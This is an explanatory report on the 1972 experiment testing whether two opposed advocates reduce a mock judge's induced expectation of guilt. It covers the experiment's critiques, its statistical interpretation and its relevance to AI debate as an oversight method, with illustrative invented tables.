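# Does Hearing Two Opposed Sides Correct a Biased Judge? Experiments from the Courtroom to AI Debate

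## The worry about judging too soon, and two ways to hold a hearing

In an adversarial trial, each side presents its own case, usually through a lawyer, while a judge or jury listens and then decides. Freedman, in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (1998), describes the listener as an "impartial and relatively passive arbiter". Courts in the United States and other common-law countries work this way. Much of continental Europe uses an inquisitorial procedure instead, in which the judge leads the questioning and gathers the facts, usually working from a case file. Lawyers have argued for more than a century about which procedure is better at finding the truth, and for most of that time they relied on impressions.

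In the early 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and the graduate student Allan Lind, all at the University of North Carolina, tested one part of the argument in the laboratory. They studied decision makers (whoever gives the verdict, whether judge, juror or experimental participant) who already expect a defendant to be guilty. They asked whether that expectation has less influence when two opposed advocates present the case than when one neutral person does. Their 1972 experiment suggested that it does, but critics soon disputed what the result meant. The question has since come up in AI safety, where some researchers propose having two AI systems argue against each other before a judge who knows less than the systems do.

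### Fuller's argument

The claim behind the experiment came from Lon Fuller, a professor at Harvard Law School. In the 1950s he took on most of the work of a Joint Conference on the professional responsibility of lawyers, run by the American Bar Association and the Association of American Law Schools. *Lon L. Fuller and the 1969 ABA Code of Professional Responsibility* (Ariens, 2023) traces the drafts. The October 1957 draft had an expanded section on the lawyer as courtroom advocate, and the bar association's journal published it in December 1958. Fuller made the same case again in an essay, "The Adversary System".

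Fuller's argument starts from a person who must both investigate and decide. She needs a working theory of the case to tell which testimony is relevant, so early on she provisionally adopts a familiar pattern, such as a drunken quarrel or a staged burglary. The theory then guides her questions, and she gives more weight and attention to evidence that fits it. By the end it has become her conclusion, although she never decided to accept it. Fuller thought this could happen without laziness or prejudice, to a conscientious person who was only trying to bring order to the inquiry. He described the danger as the human tendency "to judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar" what one does not yet fully know.

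Two advocates are supposed to keep the judge from deciding too soon. Each has a reason to keep arguing for one reading of the case until the hearing ends, so the judge always has two theories to consider and doesn't have to invent either. She can therefore put off classifying the case while its details come out. The advocates must be opposed, but they don't have to be even-handed.

American lawyers adopted the argument quickly. The drafter of the bar association's new Code of Professional Responsibility, adopted in 1969, cited the Joint Conference statement more than twenty times, more than any other reference, according to Ariens. Forty-three states made the code law in less than three years. One provision, reproduced in *Duty of the Lawyer to a Client*, repeats Fuller's phrase almost word for word and adds that the advocate's preparation lets the tribunal "come to the hearing with an open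 and neutral mind".

That addition differs slightly from Fuller's claim that the judge stays undecided while the evidence comes in. The drafters of the code said that she arrives undecided, because someone else has prepared the case. Neither claim covers a judge who arrives with a leaning she got elsewhere, and people have long suspected that many do. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, wrote that judges see so many criminals that they come to believe readily in crime. The idea that opposed advocates can correct an existing leaning goes a step beyond Fuller's argument. Thibaut, Walker and Lind took that step when they led some participants to expect guilt before the case began.

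### How a hearing runs under each procedure

The legal scholar Mirjan Damaška gave the period's fullest comparison of the two procedures in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), where he asked what we could learn about them from an experiment. He imagined a driver on trial for manslaughter after a fatal accident, and a bystander who saw the car.

Under an inquisitorial procedure, a state agency collects the evidence before trial and usually passes everything it has found to the court. The judge reads a dossier summarizing what the possible witnesses know, because she can't question a witness usefully without some understanding of the case and the witness's part in it. The bystander belongs to neither side, and a lawyer who rehearsed his testimony with him would come close to committing a crime. At trial, the judge first asks him to tell the story in his own words, interrupting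 only to help him along, clarify something or bring him back to the subject. She then questions him, partly to test whether he is believable. To an American observer, this can look more like a conversation than an interrogation. The lawyers question him last, about anything they think she missed.

Once the court has heard all the evidence, the inquisitorial trial becomes more like an adversarial one. Each side gives a partisan account of that evidence, the defence speaks last, and the defendant may make a final statement.

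Judges had even more control in the West German civil courts of the time, as LaTour, Houlden and colleagues describe in *Procedure* (1976). The judge alone set the order of the evidence. She also chose the expert witnesses from an official list, and the record of the testimony was usually a narrative dictated by the court.

Under an adversarial procedure, each side looks for its own evidence and is often reluctant to share it. If the prosecution finds the bystander first, he will probably tell his story in a lawyer's office before he tells it in court. The prosecutor then calls him and draws out the helpful parts through fairly narrow questions. After that, the defence lawyer cross-examines him to cast doubt on his reliability or get something useful from him. The judge is hearing all of this for the first time. She may ask her own questions, but she knows too little about the matter to ask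 good ones, and a higher court may reverse the judgment if she intervenes too much. Jurors mostly sit and listen.

The procedures also differ in what the parties can leave out. In an adversarial trial the two sides may agree not to raise certain facts, whereas an inquisitorial court must investigate everything relevant to the charge. Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, thought this was a serious weakness of his own system. In *The Search for Truth* (1975), he told fellow lawyers that American courts "wait passively for what the parties will present" and that judges often do not suspect that anything is missing.

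Damaška largely agreed with Fuller's central point. A judge who has read the file will form tentative hypotheses, which will influence her questions, and she may be more receptive to answers that confirm them. Judges usually know about this danger, which reduces it somewhat but does not remove it. An adversarial judge can suspend judgment for much longer. But Damaška also listed drawbacks of the adversarial procedure that Fuller's argument leaves out. A witness who prepares with a lawyer may fill gaps in his memory with what the lawyer seems to expect, and later believe that he remembers it. Skilled cross-examination can make sound testimony look doubtful. And a passive judge may never get to ask the question that matters most to her. So a procedure might keep the judge's mind open for longer and still leave her with worse material to decide on. Damaška thought it treacherous to conclude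 from arguments like these that either procedure is better at finding the truth.

Real courts rarely match either description exactly. In the purest form of inquisitorial procedure, the parties would have no lawyers, but Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) acknowledged in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* that actual inquisitorial systems make substantial use of them. They classed the West German criminal courts as "mixed" because the defence lawyer fought for the client while the prosecutor was less partisan than an American one. They described the main duty of both lawyers in Soviet criminal courts as helping the court reach a just result.

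Written rules can also be a poor guide to what courts do. West Germany's code had allowed cross-examination by the parties since 1877, but in practice nobody used it. In Spain and the Scandinavian countries the parties did examine witnesses, though not in the American manner. Cavallini and Cirillo (2024) have argued that the two systems of civil procedure are not mutually exclusive. This matters for the experiments because "adversarial" and "inquisitorial" each combine several separate features, and a laboratory study can vary only a few of them at once. One of the main objections to the 1972 experiment is that its comparison condition did not resemble a real inquisitorial court.

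### A research programme with two questions

The 1972 experiment was the first in a series. A second study looked at whether the order of presentation biases the decision maker, and a third at how lawyers choose which facts to find and pass on. LaTour and colleagues, who included Thibaut and Walker, later described these as studies of how different procedures actually work. The group then turned to how people perceive and evaluate procedures.

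This second line of work, called procedural justice, became the better known of the two. It concerns which procedures people prefer and regard as fair, and these may not be the ones that produce less biased verdicts. In experiments by Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, members of the public associated adversarial procedures mainly with fair treatment and inquisitorial ones with getting the facts right. This report is about the first line of work, which concerns the decisions themselves.

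### What "bias" means, and what an interaction effect is

"Bias" has two meanings that are easily confused. It can mean a *leaning*, where the decision maker expects a certain verdict and the expectation pulls her towards it. It can also mean *error*, where her verdicts are wrong more often than they should be, and wrong in one direction. Thibaut, Walker and Lind studied bias as a leaning. They defined it using Fuller's phrase about judging too swiftly, and in practice it meant an expectation that the defendant was guilty.

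To measure a leaning, experimenters can create one. Before the case starts, they give some participants information that makes guilt seem likely (an *induced expectation*), give the others none, and later compare the verdicts. To test whether the form of the hearing matters, they also split each group, so that some participants hear two opposed advocates and others hear a single presenter, which makes four groups in all. The numbers below are invented.

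| Invented figures: guilty verdicts per 100 participants | No induced expectation | Induced expectation of guilt | Effect of the expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral presenter | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Two opposed advocates | 48 | 55 | 7 |

The expectation adds 20 guilty verdicts with one presenter but only 7 with two advocates. Statisticians call this an *interaction effect*, because the effect of one factor (the expectation) depends on another (the form of presentation). Its size here is (70 − 50) − (55 − 48) = 13. In a real experiment, researchers would also have to check that chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap this large.

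Two advocates could lead to fewer convictions without weakening the judges' leaning. If the bottom row were 40 and 60, convictions would be 10 lower in both columns, but the expectation would still add 20, as it did with one presenter. Fuller's argument, extended to judges who arrive with a leaning, predicts a smaller gap between the columns, as in the original table, rather than an equal drop in both.

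The table also shows that a weaker leaning does not necessarily mean fewer errors. Among participants with an induced expectation, if the defendant in this invented case was innocent, 30 of every 100 were right with one presenter and 45 with two advocates, so the advocates improved accuracy. If he was guilty, the advocates reduced accuracy, from 70 right to 55. The interaction effect is 13 either way. An experimenter needs a case with a known correct answer to measure accuracy.

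### The same worry in AI debate

In an *AI debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do. The judge may be a person or another language model. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks it questions. Researchers use both to study how weaker judges might supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check.

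A judge's leaning matters here for much the same reason as in court. She starts with a *prior belief*, which is whatever she thinks about the question before she hears any argument. Because she knows less than the debaters, she may have little else to rely on when both sound convincing. One hopes that hearing the opposing argument will correct a wrong prior belief, but it may also persuade her to give up a right one. Researchers can count both kinds of change by choosing questions whose answers they already know.

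Consultancy differs from the single-presenter condition in the 1972 experiment, where one neutral person read out the facts for both sides. A consultant argues for one side without an opponent, so the judge hears the other side only if she thinks to ask about it. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, this may be because an opponent gave them facts they would otherwise not have heard, rather than because debate made them rely less on what they already believed.

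In their 1978 theory of procedure, as Sevier describes it, Thibaut and Walker themselves concluded that adversarial procedure suits legal disputes, where the aim is a just division between the parties. They recommended an inquisitorial procedure for purely scientific disputes, where the aim is to establish what is true. Many of the questions that researchers put to AI debaters have a factual right answer, so they are closer to scientific disputes than to legal ones.

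## The 1972 experiment: one presenter or two before a biased judge

Thibaut, Walker and Lind published their experiment in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1972 as *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking*. Thibaut and Walker described it again in chapter six of their 1975 book, *Procedural Justice*. In *Book Review* (1977), Diamond and Zeisel, a psychologist and a sociologist of law, doubted that the book could settle which procedure real courts should use, but they counted chapter six among its best. They also had the impression that Thibaut and Walker considered the experiment their most important study.

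### A fight in a tavern

College students acted as judges in the criminal trial of a man who had used force after someone attacked him in a tavern. They had to decide whether he had acted in lawful self-defence.

A year later, the group used a very similar case in its study of how lawyers gather facts, and Lind and colleagues summarized it there. Adams and Zemp had been close friends for years and had begun to gamble heavily together. They met at a tavern to talk about their relationship, which had become complicated. After a while, Zemp knocked Adams to the floor and threw an object towards him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass.

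The students in the 1972 experiment learned two alternative tests of self-defence. Under the subjective test, a man breaks the law if he uses more force than he thinks necessary to stop the attack. Under the objective test, he breaks it if he uses more than a reasonable person would think necessary in the same circumstances. A frightened man who wrongly believes his attacker has a knife might pass the subjective test and fail the objective one. So two students could accept the same facts and still disagree about the verdict.

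The experimenters described the fight in fifty short statements. Twenty-five suggested that the defendant's force was justified, and twenty-five suggested that it was not. The experimenters used a scaling technique to sort the statements. In the 1973 study, eight law students did this by the "method of equal-appearing intervals", which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone developed for measuring attitudes. Each rater places every statement on a scale, here from very favourable to one man to very favourable to the other, and tries to keep the steps between positions equal. A statement's score is usually the median of its ratings, and researchers tend to drop statements on which the raters disagree widely.

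The evidence as a whole favoured neither verdict, with twenty-five facts on each side, and this made bias easier to detect. If the facts had pointed strongly to guilt, most students would have convicted whatever they had expected beforehand, and the form of the hearing would have made little difference.

### The expectation, the presenters and the order

Before the hearing, the experimenters led half the students to expect guilt by reading them a series of earlier cases, in most of which the same kind of action had turned out to be unlawful. The other half started without this expectation.

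This is a fairly mild way to bias the students. They heard nothing bad about the defendant himself and learned only that people who acted in similar ways had usually broken the law. The method suits Fuller's argument because the earlier cases gave the students a familiar pattern to fit the new case into.

The hearing then took one of two forms. In the adversarial presentation, two students sat at separate tables labelled "prosecution" and "defense". The first announced the twenty-five facts that damaged the defendant, and the second announced the twenty-five that helped him. In the single-presenter condition, one person announced all fifty. Damaška notes that this presenter also kept the damaging and helpful facts in separate groups. In both conditions the student judges only listened.

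The experimenters also varied the order of the facts. Some students heard those against the defendant first, and others heard those in his favour first. With two levels of expectation, two forms of presentation and two orders, the design had eight combinations. They took interim measurements after students had heard only one group of facts, as well as final decisions.

A hearing like this deliberately leaves out most of what happens in a trial. Engel (2022) explains in *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of experiments on judges, that simplifying the situation allows a researcher to exclude other explanations. If two groups hear the same facts in the same order and only the presenters differ, a reliable difference in their verdicts must come from the presentation, though it may be hard to tell which aspect of it caused the difference.

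### What the students decided

Students without the induced expectation reached similar verdicts under both forms, and Damaška reports no statistically significant difference. Students with the expectation found the defendant guilty significantly more often when one person presented all the facts than when two advocates split the facts between them. Damaška accepted these findings as valid but later criticized the conclusions the researchers drew from the experiment.

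Diamond and Zeisel describe the same verdicts as showing that the expectation increased guilty verdicts in general, and increased them more with a single presenter than with two advocates. They also mention that whoever spoke last had the greater influence.

Diamond and Zeisel's description is better evidence for the researchers' claim than Damaška's. Lind and colleagues state the usual convention that a difference is significant if chance alone would produce it less than five times in a hundred. Suppose the gap between the two forms was 15 percentage points among students with the expectation and 11 among those without it. The first gap might be significant and the second might just miss, although they differ by only 4 points. To show an interaction effect, researchers have to test whether the gaps differ from each other. Diamond and Zeisel describe an interaction when they say that the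 expectation had a greater effect with one presenter, while Damaška's two separate comparisons would be compatible with a very small one.

Neither account gives the number of students, the share who voted guilty in each group or the results of the statistical tests. The accounts show the direction of the interaction but not its size, so the advocates could have weakened the effect of the expectation only slightly or removed it entirely. Damaška also writes that the experimenters formed panels of student judges, with biased students on some panels and unbiased students on others, but he does not say whether panel members discussed the case before deciding. If they did, the experiment produced fewer independent judgments than it had students.

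Damaška also points out that people are more willing to convict in a simulated trial than in a real one, because nobody goes to prison. We can therefore infer little about real courts from the overall conviction rate. This affects the comparison between groups less, since all of them judged the same imaginary defendant.

The researchers cautiously concluded, in a sentence that Freedman quotes, that the adversarial form "apparently counteracts judge or juror bias in favor of a given outcome". They then repeated Fuller's phrase about judging too swiftly and presented the result as support for his argument.

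The interim measurements complicate that. According to Damaška, the gap between the two forms was largest when students with the expectation had heard only the facts against the defendant. In an adversarial hearing, this was after the prosecutor had finished and before the defence had begun. Students in both conditions had heard the same twenty-five damaging statements and nothing in reply, but those who heard them from a prosecutor resisted the expectation better.

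The advocates made the most difference when the students had heard only one of them, so the content of the opposing case could not have protected the students from their expectation. The protection must have come from something about receiving the facts from a prosecutor, or from knowing that a defence would follow. In Fuller's account, the judge keeps an open mind because two people continue to argue for two readings of the evidence, but these students had not yet heard the second reading.

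### Why a prosecutor might persuade less than a neutral reader

Diamond and Zeisel suggest that the students somewhat discounted the advocates' facts because people expect an advocate to be partisan. People expect a single presenter to be balanced, which may make them less critical. The reviewers connect the finding with attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people explain one another's behaviour. A prosecutor may stress a fact because it is important or because stressing it is his job, so a listener who knows this learns less from the emphasis.

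The group's 1973 study of how lawyers gather facts supports part of this. Lind and colleagues told some law students that the opposing lawyer was working for a client. These students rated their opponent as more biased than did students who believed the opponent was helping the court. People do seem to adjust their view of a speaker to the speaker's role. But the students were acting as rival lawyers, who may be quicker than a judge to see bias in an opponent.

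However, discounting alone does not explain the interaction effect. If a student discounts both advocates equally, the two halves of the evidence still cancel and she keeps her original leaning. The invented figures below illustrate this for a student who expects guilt and hears the facts against the defendant first. Positive numbers represent support for guilt.

| Invented figures | Leaning at the start | Weight of facts against | Weight of facts in favour | Leaning halfway | Leaning at the end |
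|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reader, all facts at full weight | 2 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Two advocates, all facts at half weight | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Neutral reader, student trusts the damaging facts more | 2 | 12 | 8 | 14 | 6 |

In the first two rows, the student starts and ends with a leaning of 2. The advocates make her less confident halfway through but don't weaken her leaning by the end. They would have the same halfway effect on a student with no expectation, who would move from 0 to 10 with a neutral reader and from 0 to 5 with a prosecutor. The gap between reader and prosecutor is 5 for both students, so there is no interaction.

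The third row also assumes that the expectation changes how the student weighs the evidence. She accepts the damaging facts too easily and undervalues the others, so a leaning of 2 grows to 6. If the advocates' partisanship makes her examine all the facts more carefully, she stops doing this and finishes at 2, as in the second row. The difference between the second and third rows is 7 halfway through and 4 at the end. Similarly, the gap in the experiment was largest at the interim stage and remained in the final verdicts.

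So discounting can explain the result if it stops the expectation from influencing how students read the evidence. To test this, the experimenters could have asked students how much weight they gave each fact and how much they trusted the person who announced it. Neither Damaška nor Diamond and Zeisel mention such ratings. The interim responses of students without the expectation would also help, because simple discounting predicts a gap among them too. Damaška reports that the form of presentation made no significant difference to these students' decisions about guilt, but he gives no separate interim result for them.

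Diamond and Zeisel also say the findings fit reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm set out in 1966. According to this theory, people who feel that someone is restricting their freedom to choose try to restore it, sometimes by moving towards the option that person is arguing against. A prosecutor may provoke this resistance by openly seeking a conviction, whereas a neutral reader isn't seeking any particular outcome.

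Discounting can at most cancel the effect of the prosecutor's facts, while reactance could make a student less inclined to convict than she was before he spoke. An experimenter could check for this by asking for her judgment before the first fact and again after the prosecutor's last one, but neither account mentions an initial judgment.

There are two reasons to doubt that reactance was the main cause. First, the advocates only announced brief factual statements, which put little pressure on anyone. Second, a student who expected guilt already agreed with the prosecutor. People can resent pressure towards something they already favour, but she would probably have resisted the defence advocate more, which would have strengthened her expectation of guilt.

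A simpler explanation appears in Damaška's criticism of the design. He observed that both forms separated the damaging facts from the helpful ones, and that assigning them to different people only sharpened the division. Perhaps that sharper division was enough to produce the effect. When two people at two tables present the facts, it is easier to see that there are two complete accounts of the fight. With a single reader, a student who expects guilt may treat the defendant's facts as a few exceptions to a story she has already accepted. If so, two neutral readers would work just as well as two advocates.

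The timing of the effect counts against this explanation. The contrast between the two sides should be clearest once both have spoken, so the gap between the two forms should grow towards the end of the hearing, but it was largest while the defence was still waiting to speak.

Students in the two-presenter condition may have held back because they could see a table labelled "defense" and expected a reply. This explanation is the closest to Fuller's idea of suspended judgment, except that the judge is responding to the prospect of a second argument. It fits the large interim gap well. An experimenter could test it by telling students in the single-presenter condition that the second half of the facts would favour the defendant. If the students with two presenters held back only because they expected a reply, this warning should remove much of the gap. Neither account records what the students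 in the single-presenter condition knew about the facts still to come.

The 1972 design cannot separate distrust of the prosecutor from anticipation of the defence, because adding a second presenter also changed the presenters' roles and what the students could anticipate hearing next. A group that heard two readers introduced as neutral would have shown the effect of dividing the facts between two people. Another group could have heard a prosecutor with no defence to follow. If those students resisted their expectation as much as the students who had a defence table in front of them, then knowing that a speaker is partisan would be enough to produce the effect without an opponent.

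### Attempts to repeat the result

All of this evidence comes from college students in one laboratory. Diamond and Zeisel questioned whether the book's findings would hold for other people and wanted replications with participants who better represented the public. They made this point most strongly about the studies of fairness, where educated young people might be unusually reluctant to let a third party decide for them. But it also applies to the bias experiment, particularly if the effect depends on what people believe about lawyers. American students would have known, at least from films and television, that a prosecutor is trying to win.

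Comparing countries can help show why students resist a prosecutor. If they resist because their culture has taught them to distrust advocates, the effect should be weaker where judges do most of the questioning. If they resist because they see two tables and expect a reply, the effect should be about the same everywhere.

Lind, Thibaut and Walker took the bias experiment to other legal cultures in 1976. A year later, Diamond and Zeisel praised the group for replicating its experiments in France, Germany and England, but the only cross-national result they describe is about preferences. Students in all three countries, like those in the United States, chose the adversarial procedure when the researchers offered them several. Because that result doesn't concern verdicts, the review leaves open whether the interaction between expectation and presentation recurred in any of the three countries.

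No later study appears to have directly replicated the experiment by inducing an expectation of guilt and then comparing one neutral presenter with two advocates. Fifty years after the experiment, Engel's survey cited only the 1972 article for the finding. Others have described the conclusion more broadly than one experiment can support. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, wrote that the group claimed adversarial procedure is superior both for establishing the facts and for "combating external and internal bias".

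A later study, Kim's (2010) *Evaluation of Confession Evidence and Expert Testimony in Adversarial and Inquisitorial Trials*, addressed a similar question. It used mock trials to test how legal professionals and lay people in the United States and South Korea dealt with a coerced confession, and whether expert testimony about the confession helped them. Participants in the inquisitorial version thought the defendant more likely to be guilty, and convicted more often, than those in the adversarial version. The confession also increased convictions. Expert testimony somewhat reduced its influence, but only the lay participants used that testimony to evaluate the confession more critically.

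As in the 1972 experiment, Kim found that the adversarial form produced fewer convictions among people who had a reason to think the defendant guilty. But Kim did not give participants an expectation before the trial, and in 1972 the form of the trial made no significant difference to students without an induced expectation. The drop Kim found may therefore reflect greater caution about convicting anyone rather than a weaker leaning toward guilt.

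Kim also found that the type of trial influenced Americans more than Koreans. South Korea had an inquisitorial tradition and only began introducing juries in 2008. The difference is consistent with the idea that people respond to advocates partly based on what they have learned about lawyers from their own legal system, but the two groups would have differed in many other ways too.

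## What the experiment compared, and whether less bias means more truth

The University of Colorado Law Review published a critique of the 1972 experiment, *Legal decisionmaking and bias*, in 1973. In 1975, Damaška questioned what Thibaut, Walker and Lind had compared, and asked whether a judge who resists an expectation of guilt is any more likely to reach the right verdict.

### Settled facts and a silent judge

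Damaška begins by separating the factual questions a court must answer from the legal ones. When a driver is on trial for manslaughter, the court has to establish how fast the car was going, who was driving it, and what the driver knew and intended. Its conclusions on these points can be true or false. The court must then decide whether the driver fell short of the care the law requires, and that conclusion can only be correct or incorrect by the standards of a particular legal system. Courts hear witnesses to settle the factual questions.

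The students in 1972 had almost no factual questions to settle. The presenters announced fifty statements, and Damaška found no sign in the published description that the students were supposed to doubt any of them. The students didn't have to consider whether a witness was lying or had misremembered. They had to decide whether the force described was more than the law allowed. Under the subjective test, they also had to infer what the defendant believed, but only from the statements. Damaška thought this was closer to hearing closing arguments than evidence, although a real judge doesn't have to assume that the facts in a closing argument are accurate.

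If he is right, the finding is little evidence about which legal system is better, because continental trials also end with closing arguments from both sides, and a West German defendant would already have had whatever protection those provide. We also cannot learn from the experiment whether opposed advocates help a judge notice that a witness is lying, the benefit American lawyers usually claim for cross-examination.

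Damaška's second objection concerns the judge. He thought the core of inquisitorial procedure was an active decision maker who develops the evidence herself. Such a judge may notice a gap in the story and ask about it, or she may ask only the questions that suit her theory. The students could not ask questions in either condition; they listened in silence.

The researchers knew this. They had set out to model pure types of procedure rather than any country's courts, and Lind and colleagues described the ideal inquisitorial system as one where the decision maker "actively investigates the claims of unrepresented litigants". According to Damaška, the researchers conceded in the 1972 article that their simulation fell short of this ideal, but defended it as "considerable movement" towards the pure models. By their own definition, though, they had moved only part of the way, because they removed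 the opposed advocates but left the judge as passive as an American juror. They also added a neutral reader, who has no place in the pure type.

Diamond and Zeisel objected that the procedures in Thibaut and Walker's book differ more than real ones do. They considered the European system "basically adversary", since prosecution and defence oppose each other and most suggestions about what evidence to present come from the lawyers. They called some of the book's inquisitorial procedures parodies, including one in which the judge learns everything by questioning the parties and stops when she thinks she has heard enough.

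The complaint also applies to the bias experiment, although no such judge appears in it. A real continental defendant has a lawyer who argues against the prosecutor, but the students in the single-presenter condition heard no opposing lawyers. The experiment therefore exaggerated one difference between the two systems, the presence of opposed lawyers, and removed another, who asks the questions. Diamond and Zeisel classed this as a problem of *construct validity*, meaning that what the experimenters varied may not match what they draw conclusions about. They added that the best procedure might lie between the two extremes, in a range the experiments did not test.

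### Whether a test of a theory has to resemble a court

Lind and Walker, two members of the original group, answered this kind of criticism in *Theory testing, theory development, and laboratory research on legal issues* (1979). They proposed that researchers start with a theory of legal behaviour, test its predictions in the laboratory, revise the theory when a prediction fails, and test again. As their critics summarized this view, a simulation doesn't have to look like a court as long as it contains the variables in the theory. Lind and Walker still thought field studies and close simulations were essential for judging specific reforms.

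This is a reasonable defence against some objections. We don't need robes or a real defendant to test whether people discount what a partisan speaker tells them. But the defence does not answer the objection about the silent judge. In Fuller's account, running the inquiry leads the judge to decide too early, so an experiment in which nobody investigates leaves out a variable in the theory itself, rather than a realistic courtroom detail.

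The researchers did test a related theory, that an expectation formed before the hearing has less influence when two partisans divide the presentation between them. Their design suits that theory much better, although it does not show whether the students distrusted the prosecutor or were waiting for the defence.

Robert Hayden and Jill Anderson had criticized the group's experiments in the same journal in 1979, also because the simulations did not match the institutions. In *Questions of Validity and Drawing Conclusions from Simulation Studies in Procedural Justice*, published in the *Law & Society Review*, Anderson and Hayden (1981) agreed that simulations are useful for building theories, but thought it inconsistent to say that a simulation need not reflect the real world and then use it to recommend changes to real procedures. Diamond and Zeisel report that Thibaut and Walker had made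 such recommendations, offering their findings as support for adversarial hearings in disputes over federal disability benefits, teacher dismissals and student suspensions.

Anderson and Hayden wanted researchers to check, before making recommendations, that the simulation has the same form as the institution, that it accounts for who uses the institution and what money and knowledge they have, and that a knowledgeable lawyer would recognize the problem under study as a real one. They also warned about untested cases. If a theory about adversarial procedure holds for accidents but fails for contract disputes, and experimenters use only accident cases, their tests will support the theory without revealing its limits. The bias experiment used only one tavern fight, so its result may not hold for other kinds of case.

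Anderson and Hayden mainly criticized a study of plea bargaining by Pauline Houlden, who had taken part in many of the group's experiments. She recommended letting defendants attend the bargaining session and speak whenever they thought it would help them. Anderson and Hayden replied that many courts have no such session, because the lawyers apply a going rate they all know. In one judge's hypothetical example, a defence lawyer asks whether he can "have" one of three charges, the prosecutor asks which one, and nobody needs to mention dropping the others. Where defendants do attend, they may not say much. At pretrial conferences that researchers observed in Florida, 19 percent of the defendants present spoke more than five times, compared with 88 percent of the police.

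Houlden (1981), in *A Philosophy of Science Perspective on the Validity of Research Conclusions*, answered that her critics had misunderstood Lind and Walker, misconceived the nature of theory and misrepresented her article. She also rejected their division of realism into three kinds, and she has a point, since a defendant's ignorance of the going rate could count as more than one. But the main criticism does not depend on the division, because anyone who recommends changing a procedure still has to show that the procedure works roughly as the recommendation assumes.

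Houlden's study also gives some support to Diamond and Zeisel's doubt that students can represent other adults. She questioned both psychology undergraduates and inmates of a Florida detention center, and Anderson and Hayden note that the two groups' answers differed in several ways. Because the questions were about plea bargaining, the differences do not show that other adults would have reacted differently to the advocates in 1972.

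### A case where the evidence could not decide

The facts in the tavern case were exactly balanced, so the expectation of guilt was enough to sway the students. Damaška compared them to Buridan's donkey, which stands between two equal haystacks and cannot move towards either without a push.

If one judge starts out thinking guilt and innocence equally likely, and another thinks guilt 80 percent likely, balanced evidence leaves them 30 percentage points apart. If the evidence is twenty times more likely to turn up when the defendant is guilty than when he is innocent, they end up putting the probability of guilt at about 95 and 99 percent. If it points just as strongly to innocence, they end up at about 5 and 17 percent. In a clear case, then, a judge's initial expectation would seldom change the verdict.

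Criminal courts in the United States also tell jurors to convict only if they have no reasonable doubt about guilt. Damaška thought that, with this instruction, even the biased students might have shown no significant difference between the two forms of hearing. This is plausible, since twenty-five facts in the defendant's favour should leave most people with some doubt, but he had no data on it.

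Damaška then narrowed the finding to the claim that, in close cases, a summary of established facts by two opposed speakers does more than a summary by one speaker to counteract a judge's inclination to convict because she expects guilt. This seems to me the right reading of the experiment, except that "close cases" is slightly too broad, since the experiment used only one case.

### When following an expectation is more accurate

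These results don't show whether the students who resisted their expectation judged better. The researchers mentioned a widespread belief that biased judges make more mistakes, but they had no independent standard for whether the defendant's force was lawful. Damaška pointed out that the students who followed their bias may have been the ones who judged correctly.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 similar cases are unlawful, and that the evidence in each is evenly balanced. A judge who expects such cases to be unlawful and follows that expectation convicts everyone and is right 80 times. A judge who ignores the expectation has nothing else to go on, so she might as well toss a coin, and she is right about 50 times. If the expectation is false and only 20 of the 100 cases are unlawful, the first judge is right 20 times and the second is still right about 50 times.

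| Invented figures: 100 cases with balanced evidence | Right verdicts | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 unlawful, judge follows expectation | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 80 unlawful, judge tosses a coin | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 20 unlawful, judge follows expectation | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| 20 unlawful, judge tosses a coin | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The coin halves the number of false convictions whether the expectation is true or false, but it reduces total errors only when the expectation is false. More generally, let *p* be the share of cases that are unlawful and *c* the share in which the judge convicts. If the evidence doesn't help her tell the cases apart, she is right in *pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) of them. Convicting less often raises her accuracy only if *p* is below one half, but it always lowers the share of cases that end in a false conviction, which is (1 − *p*)*c*.

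Damaška insisted on keeping these two goals separate. A procedure that counteracts an expectation of guilt should produce fewer false convictions, but it may produce more errors overall. How to divide the errors between innocent and guilty defendants depends on values other than finding the truth. In the example where the expectation is true, flipping the coin saves 10 innocent people from conviction and lets 40 guilty people go. That is an improvement only if convicting an innocent person is more than four times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Anyone who believes this should acquit all 100 defendants, because acquitting the rest would also free four guilty people for each innocent person saved.

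The experimenters' earlier cases were not drawn from any true rate, so we cannot say which rows of the table apply to the students. The cases may have been a legitimate guide. Common-law judges have traditionally taken their standards from precedents, and a student can learn something from a series of earlier rulings about how much force courts consider reasonable. In Sevier's summary, the outcomes of similar prior cases influenced decision makers in the inquisitorial condition but not those in the adversarial one. That could also mean the advocates led students to ignore relevant precedents.

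American and continental lawyers disagree about when prior knowledge counts as bias. Damaška gives the example of Jack Ruby, whom millions saw on television shooting Lee Harvey Oswald. Continental observers were puzzled that an American court wanted jurors who knew nothing about the facts, since it surely did not want a finding that contradicted the broadcast. In continental systems, a judge who has read the case file is more like a scientist with a tentative hypothesis. She is disqualified only if she has a personal stake in the case or has closed her mind.

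An accurate expectation can still lead a judge to the wrong conclusion if it distorts how she weighs the evidence. Suppose a judge correctly believes that 80 percent of similar defendants are guilty, or odds of 4 to 1. She then hears evidence that is ten times as likely if this defendant is innocent as if he is guilty. The odds of guilt should fall to 4 to 10, a probability of about 29 percent. If her expectation leads her to treat the evidence as only twice as likely under innocence, she arrives at 4 to 2, or about 67 percent, and may well convict. Correcting that mistake would make her more accurate even though her expectation was true.

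Advocates should reduce a judge's errors on average if they stop her from misreading the evidence, but they will increase her errors if they only make her disregard an accurate expectation. The 1972 results fit the first possibility somewhat better, but the researchers could not measure accuracy because the case had no right answer.

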